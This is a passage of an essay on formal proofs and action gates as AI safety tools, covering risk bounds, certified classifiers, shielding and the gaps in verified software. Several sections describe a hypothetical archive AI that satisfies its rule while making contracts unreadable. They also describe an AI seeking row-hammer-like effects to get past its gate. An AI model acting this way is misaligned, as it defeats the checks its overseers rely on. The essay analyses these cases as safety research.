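This can require extreme caution. If the true theory has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the company accepts a 10 per cent chance of error, α must be below 0.0001. The method then keeps theory D as well, and the calculated risk of the deletion rises to 90 per cent. The company doesn't know *P*\*, because it doesn't know which theory is true, so it has to assume a minimum value for it.

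The guarantee holds only if the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero and the system calculates the posteriors correctly. Bengio and colleagues prove another bound for independent observations from an unchanging source. After enough data, the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm gives a risk at least as high as the true risk. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns does not produce independent observations.

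They tested both bounds in a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions. Each action has ten known yes-or-no features, and a hidden list, one of 1,024 possible lists, determines which features raise the reward. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and the episode ends. The agent prefers high rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each.

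When α was close to 1, the cautious gate rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values it performed much like the gate that uses average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Because all 1,024 lists were equally likely at the start, the theorem provides no guarantee unless α is below 1/1,024. The guarantee therefore applied only when α was near 0, where the gate rejected almost everything.

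Small risks can add up even if the gate calculates the risk of every action correctly. If it allowed actions with a 10 per cent risk, and the agent took one at each of 25 steps, the probability of an explosion would be about 93 per cent. The risk threshold for a single action must therefore depend on how many actions the agent will take.

Bengio and colleagues leave several problems open, including how to limit excessive caution and how to calculate posteriors for realistic sets of theories. They expect to use a neural network for these calculations, which would introduce errors that the theorem doesn't cover. The agent might then learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

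### Ten deletions

How much capability an AI loses to an action gate depends on which useful actions have certificates. In an example with invented numbers, the archive AI proposes ten deletions, and the gate requires the contents of every file with a signed contract to survive byte for byte.

| Proposed deletion | Gigabytes | Certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate recordings | 180 | found |
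| Duplicate database backups | 120 | found |
| Duplicate photographs | 70 | found |
| Duplicate scans | 40 | found |
| Duplicate installation files | 30 | found |
| Duplicate memos | 10 | found |
| Compressed folders whose files all have copies elsewhere | 250 | exists, but the prover runs out of time |
| Second scans of contracts, with legible first scans elsewhere | 150 | none, because the two scans differ in some bytes |
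| An encrypted mailbox that in fact contains no contracts | 50 | none, because the axioms leave its contents open |
| Unlabelled scans with the only legible copy of a lease | 100 | none, because the deletion breaks the rule |

Without a gate, the AI would free 1,000 gigabytes and destroy the lease. If each freed gigabyte scores 1 and a lost contract scores −10,000, as before, the total is −9,000. With the gate, the AI carries out six of the ten deletions and frees 450 gigabytes.

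The gate correctly blocks the deletion of the unlabelled scans. The company would have accepted the other nine deletions, which total 900 gigabytes, but the gate blocks half of that amount. Of those 450 gigabytes, 250 are blocked because the prover is too weak, 150 because a rule is stricter than the company needs, and 50 because information is missing.

A better prover would find the certificate for the compressed folders and raise the total to 700 gigabytes. This adds no risk, since the same checker examines every proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues suggest that AI could provide such provers fairly safely, because a system trained only to interact with a theorem prover needs no way to act on the world. However, even a better prover can't help with the mailbox until somebody supplies the password.

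The company could also loosen the specification and count any other scan of the same pages as a copy. The original prover would then find a certificate for the second scans, but also for the unlabelled scans if the archive contained an unreadable scan of the lease. The total would again be 700 gigabytes, but the lease would be gone, and the result would be −9,300. The company would do better to count only legible scans, but then somebody would have to define "legible" formally.

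If the company doesn't trust the AI, it has to compare using the AI behind the gate with not using it at all. Suppose a simple trusted script can free 200 gigabytes by finding duplicates with the same name. The untrusted AI behind the gate frees 450, so the gate lets the company free 250 gigabytes more. The advantage is greatest when good actions are hard to find but easy to prove safe. For example, translating a program into another language can take great skill, but if both programs have an exact mathematical meaning, a checker can verify a proof that they behave alike.

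Once the AI proposes every deletion that the prover can certify, the gate limits how much space it can free. A more intelligent AI might recognise another 5,000 gigabytes of files that the staff will never need again, but it can't delete them unless it can prove that they contain no contracts. To do that, it must also be better at finding proofs, or somebody must give the gate a more informative world model. Time can also be a limit, since a car that must swerve within half a second can use only the proofs that its computer finds by then, and otherwise has to rely on its backup.

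## How much capability certification has cost in practice

The archive AI's losses behind its gate were invented numbers. Researchers have measured real losses for image classifiers, simple learning agents and ordinary software. Unlike the random programs in Pérez-Acle's simulations, people built these systems to do something. The measurements cover three costs that are easy to confuse:

- Lost performance: the certified system does its task worse than an uncertified one would.
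- Refusals: the system has a good answer or action but can't use it, because nobody has found a proof.
- Proving effort: people or computers spend time looking for proofs.

Certification can have a large drawback in one respect and almost none in another. A program that took years to verify may run as fast as any other. A gate that stops every proof attempt after a millisecond uses almost no computing time on proofs, but it may block nearly everything.

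### Image classifiers

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a neural network receives 3,072 numbers on a scale from 0 to 255. An attacker can often make the network mistake a ship for a frog by changing each number too little for a person to notice. For a photograph *x* with the correct label *y*, researchers therefore try to prove that the network gives the label *y* to every image whose colour values are all within ε of those of *x*. They usually set ε to 2/255 or 8/255, which means 2 or 8 steps on the scale.

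Standard accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network labels correctly. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share for which a verifier proves the property above. Researchers also report the share of images on which a set of known attacks fails. With a sound verifier, this share is at least as high as certified accuracy, because no attack can succeed where a proof rules it out.

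A verifier calculates, layer by layer, the range each neuron's value can take. Suppose an input lies between 1 and 3, two neurons each pass it on unchanged, and the output is the first neuron minus the second, plus 1. The output is always 1. But a verifier that treats the neurons as independent can only bound the output between 1 − 3 + 1 = −1 and 3 − 1 + 1 = 3, so it can't prove that the output is positive. If it splits the input range into four pieces of width 0.5, it finds that the output is at least 0.5 in each piece, which proves that the output is positive. In the worst case, the time needed for this splitting grows exponentially with the size of the network.

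Certified training makes the proofs easier by including the verifier's pessimistic bounds in the quantity that training minimises, so the network learns weights for which rough bounds are enough. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compared networks trained this way with networks of the same seven-layer design trained only against attacks. The certified accuracies in this table cover the first 500 test images.

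| ε | Training | Standard accuracy | Attacks fail | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | attacks only | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | certified | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | attacks only | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | certified | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

Compared with adversarial training, certified training lowered standard accuracy by about 7 percentage points at the smaller perturbation size (ε) and 23 at the larger. The loss compared with ordinary training is greater, because adversarial training also lowers accuracy. Ordinary classifiers routinely exceed 95 per cent on CIFAR-10.

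The uncertified networks withstood the attacks on more images than the certified ones. They may be more robust, although a stronger attack could show otherwise. Given up to ten minutes per image, the verifier could prove almost nothing about them. A developer who requires a proof may therefore have to choose the network that does worse in every test.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give slightly better figures for another network of this type. At ε = 2/255 it has a standard accuracy of 83.54 per cent and a certified accuracy of 66.04 per cent. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images, and the reported percentages imply the following breakdown:

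| Result | Images |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong label on the unchanged image | 1,646 |
| Correct label, but a small change can alter it | 1,092 |
| Correct label, but the verifier ran out of time | 658 |
| Correct label and a proof | 6,604 |

A system that answered only when it had a proof would withhold 1,750 correct answers. For 1,092 of these, no proof exists because the property is false. The verifier ran for more than 180 hours on the other 658 without reaching a verdict, so these are the only ones a better verifier could certify.

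A wider version of the network has a higher standard accuracy, 85.37 per cent, but its certified accuracy is 60.28 per cent, and the verifier ran out of time on 1,433 images. If the verifier had proved the network robust on all of those images, its certified accuracy would be 74.6 per cent, compared with at most 72.6 per cent for the narrower network. A weak verifier can therefore give the more robust network a lower certified accuracy.

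Once a classifier is in use, nobody knows the correct label of a new photograph, so a proof can show only that small changes to the photograph won't change the classifier's label, which may be wrong.

Published scores in this field are probably too high. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that researchers commonly tune training settings on the same test images they use for the final score. When Kaulen et al. tuned on separate images instead, the results were always worse.

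The same paper compared old and new training methods after tuning them equally carefully. At the smaller ε, recent methods gave real improvements, in one case more than a percentage point in both standard and certified accuracy. At 8/255, the oldest method tested still gave some of the best combinations of the two. De Palma notes that networks designed to limit how fast the output can change as the input changes do better at this ε. Part of the stall may therefore be specific to ordinary networks.

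### The size of network that verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is an annual contest between verification programs. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a verifier must either prove the property or produce a counterexample. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 problems, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them. A selection shows that difficulty doesn't depend only on a network's number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts:

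| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Settled by the best verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| Generation of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

Verifiers can handle networks with tens of millions of parameters when only a few inputs vary. They have more trouble with a smaller network when every colour value in a photograph can vary, although this may be partly because the easiest photograph problems had been removed.

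The largest network in the contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. One set of problems used transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Because transformers are hard to verify, the proposers cut them down to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

The verifiers also made mistakes in the contest. The organisers recorded 94 answers from one leading program, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. For now, people have to trust the verifier when it claims that a property holds, but the organisers hope eventually to require a proof of each such claim.

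### Filters on a learning agent's actions

A reinforcement learning agent may do a lot of damage before it learns what to avoid. A shield is an action gate that operates both during and after learning. It uses a model of the environment to calculate the risk of each action, and blocks any action whose risk is above a limit.

Suppose an agent crosses an icy floor beside a pool of lava, and each step has a 5 per cent chance of sliding it one tile towards the lava. On a tile next to the lava, the risk of sliding in is 5 per cent. One row further away, the agent would have to slide twice in succession, so the risk is 0.25 per cent, and another row away it is about 0.0125 per cent. A shield with a limit of 1 per cent keeps the agent off the tiles next to the lava, and a limit of 0.1 per cent keeps it off the next row too. The agent may have to take a longer route, and if the only route runs beside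 the lava, it never reaches its goal.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in small grid worlds, including one with slippery floors and lava. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into the lava. Shielded agents with risk limits of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent earned high rewards early in training and slipped only a few times. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it slipped into the lava throughout training.

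In another of these worlds, an opponent tries to catch the agent. Without a shield, the agent never learned to avoid the opponent, so it kept getting caught and its reward stayed low. The shield allowed no risk of being caught, even if the opponent made the best possible moves. The shielded agent only had to learn the task, not how to escape, so in this case the shield improved performance.

These results depend on an accurate model of a small environment. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) claims that its shield keeps the agent within a safety limit throughout training and still allows the best behaviour possible within that limit. But the method assumes that the environment is finite and that the designers already know how actions lead to danger.

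When the model of the environment isn't known in advance, the shield has to learn it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a shield, which updates its model after every 1,000 attempts at the task. The experiment compares it with an unshielded agent and with an "oracle" shield that has the true model from the start. The paper predicts that the oracle will outperform every other method. The difference between the two shields would measure the performance lost by learning the model, separately from the performance lost by blocking dangerous actions.

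Ray's gate for language-model agents had no such model, and it reduced the number of tasks they completed. The grid-world results are therefore weak evidence that a filter would reduce capability only slightly in an agent that reads email or manages files.

### Writing proofs by hand and with AI

The classic example of the effort a proof takes is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and his colleagues reported a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code matched a formal specification. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, while the proof, which was around 200,000 lines long, took about 20. About 9 of those 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and the team estimated that the proof for a similar kernel would take about 6. The kernel still ran nearly as fast as the fastest comparable kernels without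 a proof.

Much of this kind of work consists of finding statements that a verifier needs but can't find on its own. For example, a program that finds the largest number in a list might go through the list and store the largest number so far, *m*. A verifier can't try every possible list, so somebody supplies an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout. Here the invariant is that after *i* numbers, *m* is the largest of the first *i*. The verifier checks that this holds after the first number and that each further step preserves it. At the end of the list, *m* must then be the largest number in it.

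AI systems have become good at supplying such statements. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) includes results on 782 tasks in which a model fills in the missing annotations in programs written in Dafny, a language with an automatic verifier. The best of nine models solved 89.2 per cent of the tasks, and 96.8 per cent were solved by at least one. When this set of tasks first appeared in 2024, the best model solved about 68 per cent.

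"Vericoding" means an AI writes both the program and the proof from a formal specification. On the Verina tasks, the best model succeeded on 76.4 per cent in Dafny but only 30.7 per cent in Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. On 4,006 tasks in Lean, the best model solved 38 per cent. A model can fail a task even when a proof exists. In Verus, 46.8 per cent of the tasks were solved by at least one model, so the best model missed many that another solved.

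These models are now a year old, and most of the tasks are much smaller than a kernel. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) also uses Dalek Bench, in which a model completes and repairs Lean proofs inside an existing software project. That task is closer to the seL4 work, where a proof about one function has to fit with thousands of others.

AI can also write the verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to write a neural network verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It came second in VNN-COMP 2026, settling 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner. Using AI reduces the work of building a verifier, but nobody has proved Vibecheck correct.

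The largest recent collection of AI-written proofs is a set of 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. An unreleased model wrote them, and they cover 372 families of related results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that many of the proofs have versions in Lean. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites Scientific American as reporting that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. By contrast, a human engineer had to choose the intermediate results in the Intel verification that Yudkowsky used as his template.

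The three hours are an average for the published results only, but OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If the model spent three hours on every problem, each family of results took about 32 hours, which is still far less than 20 person-years. But Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean, which a computer can check. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. OpenAI warns that results without a Lean version may have problems, and nobody has independently verified its claims, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* points out.

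### Which costs are falling

The effort needed for proofs is falling fastest. When researchers first tried to verify the aircraft networks in VNN-COMP, an older example than the AI-written proofs, some properties took days and the checks on others never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, though faster hardware accounts for some of the difference.

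Better provers reduce refusals, but only where a proof exists and the extra effort can find it. Kaulen and his co-authors found that the best combinations of standard and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not change when they cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image. For one training method, the total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208, so most of the additional computing had gained very little. New methods of proof may help more than longer searches, as the range of results on the vericoding tasks suggests.

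The performance lost to certification follows no general trend. seL4 lost little, and performance improved in the grid world with the opponent. Image classifiers still lose a lot, and progress at 8/255 has nearly stopped. A programmer can often rewrite code that fails verification, as in the eBPF example, but nobody has an equally reliable way to rewrite a trained network. Certified training also changes what the network learns.

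The theorems behind these measurements prove that small changes to a photograph don't change its label, that an agent in a grid stays within a risk limit, or that a program matches its specification, but none of them proves that an AI is friendly.

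## What a valid proof leaves unguaranteed

Suppose a checker has accepted a proof that the archive AI never destroys a signed contract. The contracts may still be in danger, because a proof constrains only what its axioms and its final statement describe. The company can rely on the result only if four further premises are true:

- The proof contains no error, and the checker works correctly.
- The AI that runs is the one the proof describes.
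- The world behaves as the world model describes.
- The specification covers everything the company wants to protect.

If all four premises hold, the contracts are safe, so the probability of a loss is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. With invented values of 1 in a million for the proof, 1 in 1,000 for the running AI, 1 in 50 for the world model and 1 in 20 for the specification, this bound is about 7.1 per cent. A checker a thousand times more reliable would barely change the bound, but a better specification could lower it a lot.

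Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, compare such premises to the small print of an insurance policy, which few people read until something goes wrong. In February 2018 they counted over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project explained on its own website that its proofs do not guarantee this. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told them that he had needed about a week's work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

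### What the specification leaves out

Cryptographers have called their schemes "provably secure" for decades. Luke Muehlhauser, writing for MIRI in 2013, used their record to show how little the phrase can mean. One of his examples is the encryption scheme Michael Rabin published in 1979. The recipient publishes a number *n*, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a number *m*, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after division by *n*. Decrypting the message requires finding a square root of that remainder modulo *n*, which is easy for someone who knows the primes.

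Rabin proved that anyone who can find these roots efficiently can also factor *n* efficiently. Suppose *n* is 77 and you pick the number 10. Its square, 100, leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The only other numbers below 77 whose squares leave this remainder are 32, 45 and 67. Someone who receives only the 23 can't know that you started from 10, so half the time they will answer 32 or 45. If they answer 32, the difference from 10 is 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77, and you have factored *n*.

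Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the scheme becomes much easier to break if an attacker can trick the owner into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. The attacker can then follow Rabin's own proof, using the owner to find the roots. The theorem is still true, but it covers only attackers who must find the roots themselves. It also assumes that factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. In another of Muehlhauser's cases, Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked an early version of the RSA encryption system in 1998 by studying the error messages it returned after failed attempts.

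Verified software has similar gaps. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three programs that keep copies of the same data on several servers. The specification of one, IronFleet, did not require the servers to carry out each request only once. A network can deliver the same request twice, so without this requirement a customer might pay twice. IronFleet did filter out duplicates, but when the researchers disabled the filter by changing seven lines of code, the verifier still accepted the program. The developers already knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness didn't include this requirement.

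The other specification error was a slip in an example program for Chapar, another of the three systems. In the program, one user uploads a photo and then a post about it. The developers wanted to verify that anyone who can see the post can also see the photo, but the check tested the post a second time instead of the photo, so it could never fail.

One way to find such gaps is to break the program on purpose and check whether it still passes verification. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that does this by disabling random pieces of code. For three of IronFleet's functions, it needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to find a version that no longer filtered duplicates but still passed. The archive company could test its specification this way, though it would find only the gaps that its changes happened to expose.

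A theorem can also rule out errors that aren't part of its statement. In *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, Chlipala considers a program that finds the shortest route through a network. One could prove that it returns a shortest route, that it returns some route, or only that it returns a list of points in the network. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, aren't part of any of these theorems, but each theorem would be false if the program had one, because an attacker could use it to make the program return almost anything. Such proofs therefore protect well against attacks that take over a program, but not against harms that leave the theorem true, such as a payment made twice.

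### Where the world differs from the model

In most models of a computer, a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. In 2014, researchers showed that repeatedly accessing one row of cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an attack known as row-hammer. As Murray and van Oorschot explain, the attack does not refute any theorem about a verified program, because those theorems are about a model in which the attack can't happen.

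They also discuss Spectre, an attack that became public in January 2018. Consider a program that reads entry *i* of a table only after checking that the table has an entry *i*. Many processors guess the result of the check and start reading before the check finishes. If the guess was wrong, they discard the value, but by then the read has changed the cache, a small fast memory, and an attacker can detect the change by timing later reads. Someone could have used a model of the processor without this guessing to prove that the program affects only the expected parts of the cache.

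In November 2012 the seL4 team finished a proof, which took 3.5 person-years, that the kernel can stop separate programs from passing information to each other. The team warned in writing that a hidden channel might still exist in parts of the hardware that the kernel never reads. Within a month Anna Lyons found one on the processor for which the team had verified the kernel. The processor kept a small piece of internal state that the kernel did not clear when it switched between programs, so one program could leave a signal there for the next. The model used in the proof left this state out because the kernel never used it.

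After this failure, the team took a far more detailed model of the processor's instructions and tried to prove that no other such state existed. Murray and van Oorschot show that even this model has oddities. The manufacturer's manual leaves the results of some instructions unknown, and these results may vary from moment to moment, but the model represents all of them by one fixed value. One could therefore prove within the model that such an instruction always gives the same result, which is false of real chips. Murray and van Oorschot think the mismatch probably does no harm to the proofs that researchers have actually built on the model, but a model that is accurate enough for some theorems can still be wrong for others.

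### Where the running system differs from the proved one

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in the three verified systems:

| Location | Bugs |
| --- | --- |
| Code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and memory | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| The verified protocols for keeping servers in agreement | 0 |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. One, in a system called Verdi, lost data. Verdi regularly saved a snapshot of its data to disk, but it emptied the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between those steps destroyed both. Another bug let a client insert a second command into a request by including a line break. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them.

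The verified code itself could fail for lack of memory. One function in Verdi lists the updates that a server has missed and calls itself once for each update. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed. The proof covered the function's result but not the memory needed to compute it.

The developers of the seL4 kernel publish the assumptions behind their proofs. Klein (2009) and his co-authors assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct, and proved everything else. An automatic tool now verifies the compiled kernel, so users who choose moderate optimisation no longer have to trust the compiler. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs still leave out about 1,200 lines of boot code and assume that the kernel's routines for managing caches and address translation are correct.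 Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, adds that the hardware must not have been tampered with and must run within its operating conditions.

Some assumptions restrict how people may use the system. The proof about information flow in seL4 assumes that users have turned off the mechanism that delivers signals from devices to programs, so it doesn't cover a kernel with that mechanism on. Sometimes nobody runs the verified version. Murray and van Oorschot describe a security proof for a version of WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, with an extra message added to make it easier to analyse. It is unclear to outsiders what the proof implies about the version people use.

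A proof about a design leaves even more room for the code to differ from what was proved. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* discusses Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. Raft has a formal specification, which many teams have turned into code by hand. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but it is right that code written from a verified design, whether by a person or a language model, is only as good as the writer's assumptions.

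Neural networks have a version of this problem in their arithmetic. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, warns that a proof becomes irrelevant if it treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact. Adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 in the usual 64-bit format, which has no room for the last digit of the sum. A proof that the result is positive, if it assumed exact numbers, would therefore not hold for the program.

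### Errors in the proof or the checker

People make mistakes in proofs. In 2007, Alexandra Boldyreva and her colleagues published a new kind of digital signature, called OMS, with a four-page security proof. Two years later, another team showed that the scheme was easy to break. The proof contained an error that nobody had noticed. Muehlhauser uses the case to argue that people can never be certain of a complex proof. A machine checker would have required a justification for the faulty step, so his argument applies mainly to proofs that only humans have checked.

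But the programs around a checker can fail too. IronFleet came with a tool that ran the verifier and read its output. If the component that searches for proofs crashed, the verifier first reported no errors and then printed a message about the crash. The tool stopped reading after the first message, so when the crash occurred it accepted every program, including programs that asserted something false. Fonseca and colleagues noticed this because their copy combined a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries, which caused the crash. Another bug made the verifier report no errors when a user interrupted it.

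Both bugs were outside the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. In each case, a program treated the absence of an error message as success. A checker that requires a certificate avoids this, since a crashed prover doesn't produce one. Chlipala recommends proof assistants, which use the same small checker for every kind of theorem, so people have only one checker to trust.

### What the proofs did prevent

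Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the three systems and searched specifically for errors in the verified protocols, but found none. They also reviewed a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs, and found protocol errors in all four, 12 in total. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger, do more and have far more users. Still, protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to program correctly, and the proofs seem to have prevented errors where developers applied them. The 12 protocol errors were about 2 per cent of the 555 errors in the sample. Most of the others were in storage and management tools, where none of the three verified systems had a comparable proof.

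The evidence about compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code, is similar. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 bugs from three years of testing compilers with random programs. Eleven were in CompCert, a verified compiler. But *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the 2011 paper's finding that CompCert had none of the middle-stage errors found in every other compiler. As of early 2011, about six years of processor time had turned up no wrong translations in the newest version of CompCert, and it was the only compiler tested with that result.

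John Regehr, one of the researchers, later ran a million random programs through each of two newer versions of CompCert, again without finding a wrong translation. The same tests found only one in GCC, a popular compiler without a proof. The unverified compilers had become so good that random testing showed barely any difference between them and CompCert, but CompCert's proof also covers all the programs that a random generator is unlikely to write.

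These cases support Klein's 2009 point about seL4 that the proof removes thousands of lines of code from the places where an attacker could look for flaws, but leaves the proof's assumptions open to attack.

### An archive agent that keeps its rule

The gaps described so far are oversights that someone might find by chance, but an AI that searches for effective plans can find them systematically.

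Suppose the company's specification is that the AI never calls the delete instruction on a file registered as a signed contract. An action gate checks every call. The AI tries to free as much storage as possible, and the contracts are high-resolution scans that take up 300 gigabytes. The AI calls a conversion tool that replaces each page with a picture 40 pixels wide, which frees almost 300 gigabytes but makes the contracts unreadable. The AI has never called the delete instruction on a contract, so the specification still holds and the proof is valid.

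The company could add the conversion tool to its list of forbidden calls, but the AI could still overwrite the files, truncate them, or encrypt them and lose the key. It is better to require that a byte-for-byte copy of every signed contract always exist. This rule covers all these methods and any that nobody at the company has thought of, provided that the world model correctly describes what each tool does to a file.

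Now suppose that the oldest contracts are in a format that only one program can open, and this program takes up 30 gigabytes. The AI deletes the program. Every contract is still intact, but again nobody can read the oldest ones. To exclude this, the company has to state formally what it means for a person to be able to read a contract, and the world model has to include whatever software and equipment that person needs.

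This can happen with any AI that prefers permitted plans that free more space, even one that isn't malicious and doesn't understand what a contract is.

### Why omissions matter more as capability grows

A weak AI that knows only how to remove duplicates will never think of the conversion tool. A more capable AI considers more plans, including more that cause harm the specification doesn't mention. Suppose 1 in 10,000 permitted plans causes such harm. An AI that considers 100 plans has about a 1 per cent chance of finding at least one such plan. With 100,000 plans, the chance is above 99.99 per cent.

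An AI can find a harmful plan without choosing it. If harmful plans score no better or worse than others, the plan with the highest score is harmful only 1 time in 10,000, however many plans the AI considers. The danger grows with capability when harmful plans tend to score higher, as they do in the archive, because protecting the contracts uses gigabytes of space. An AI that considers enough plans will then almost certainly choose a harmful one.

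The same applies to the world model. An AI that can run its own code on the company's computers and would gain from getting past the gate has a reason to look for effects like row-hammer, and a more capable AI is more likely to find one.

This argument has limits. If a program can affect the world only by deleting files that have a logged copy, greater intelligence gives it few new ways to do harm. A capable AI can also help people find the gaps in a specification, if it has no reason to hide them. But the good record of verified software is weak evidence about AI systems that search for ways around their specifications, because it comes from programs that don't search for them.

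### The dispute between Dickson and Omohundro

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that in the near future, no proof will give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats. Dickson is criticizing proposals by Tegmark and Omohundro and by Dalrymple and colleagues. His main argument is that proofs are about symbols, and nobody has a model of the physical world precise enough to turn those proofs into guarantees about the world itself.

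One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software would not fail because of faults in its own code. The proof did not guarantee that the rover would land safely. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and software accounts for around 20 per cent of the risk, according to an analysis Dickson cites. Perfect software would therefore reduce the chance of failure only from 50 per cent to about 40 per cent.

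Dickson then considers the DNA machines in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan. Proving an order safe would mean predicting what a new virus does to people, which would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, the most advanced simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. The simulation would also need to start from measurements of a real body. Google's researchers had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and that already produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson expects AI to help find proofs, but he doubts it will supply such models before the dangers arrive.

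He also asks how a customer could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and inspecting every transistor is impractical. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Guaranteeing that a machine matches its proof would therefore require continual physical inspections, whereas anyone can check a mathematical proof on their own.

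A commenter objected that Dickson had attacked a much more ambitious plan than the one proposed. The guaranteed-safety proposals include DNA machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens, and proving this does not require simulating bodies. The correction is fair, but the narrower property gives less protection. A machine that compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences needs hardly any model of biology, but its specification is incomplete, so it will make a dangerous virus that is not on the list.

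Omohundro replied to Dickson that he and Tegmark mainly wanted proofs for mundane things: software without security holes, hardware that doesn't leak signals, and reliable records of how a component was made and maintained. Deciding which DNA is safe or how a car should drive through a city might come later. They first wanted infrastructure that hostile AI systems can't exploit, including secure hardware that limits how much computing an AI can use.

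He compared this to building bridges. Engineers have design rules that work, and one can write them in the language of a proof assistant. An untrusted AI could then supply a bridge design with a proof that the design follows the rules. Like Yao, he considered tests inadequate against an attacker who looks for unusual cases.

Another participant answered that the design rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could obey every rule and still build in a fault, which is how the archive agent behaves. The proof would establish that the design follows the rules, but the rules would be an incomplete specification.

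Omohundro thought that better guarantees about a ship's components could help to prevent accidents like the one in 2024, when a container ship lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. A critic asked what a proof about the ship's power supply would be based on. The problem is far too complicated at the level of basic physics, and it is trivial in a circuit diagram because the power sources in diagrams never fail. Omohundro conceded that proofs can't prevent physical failures in general, and that the aim is to put limits on how likely they are and how much damage they do.

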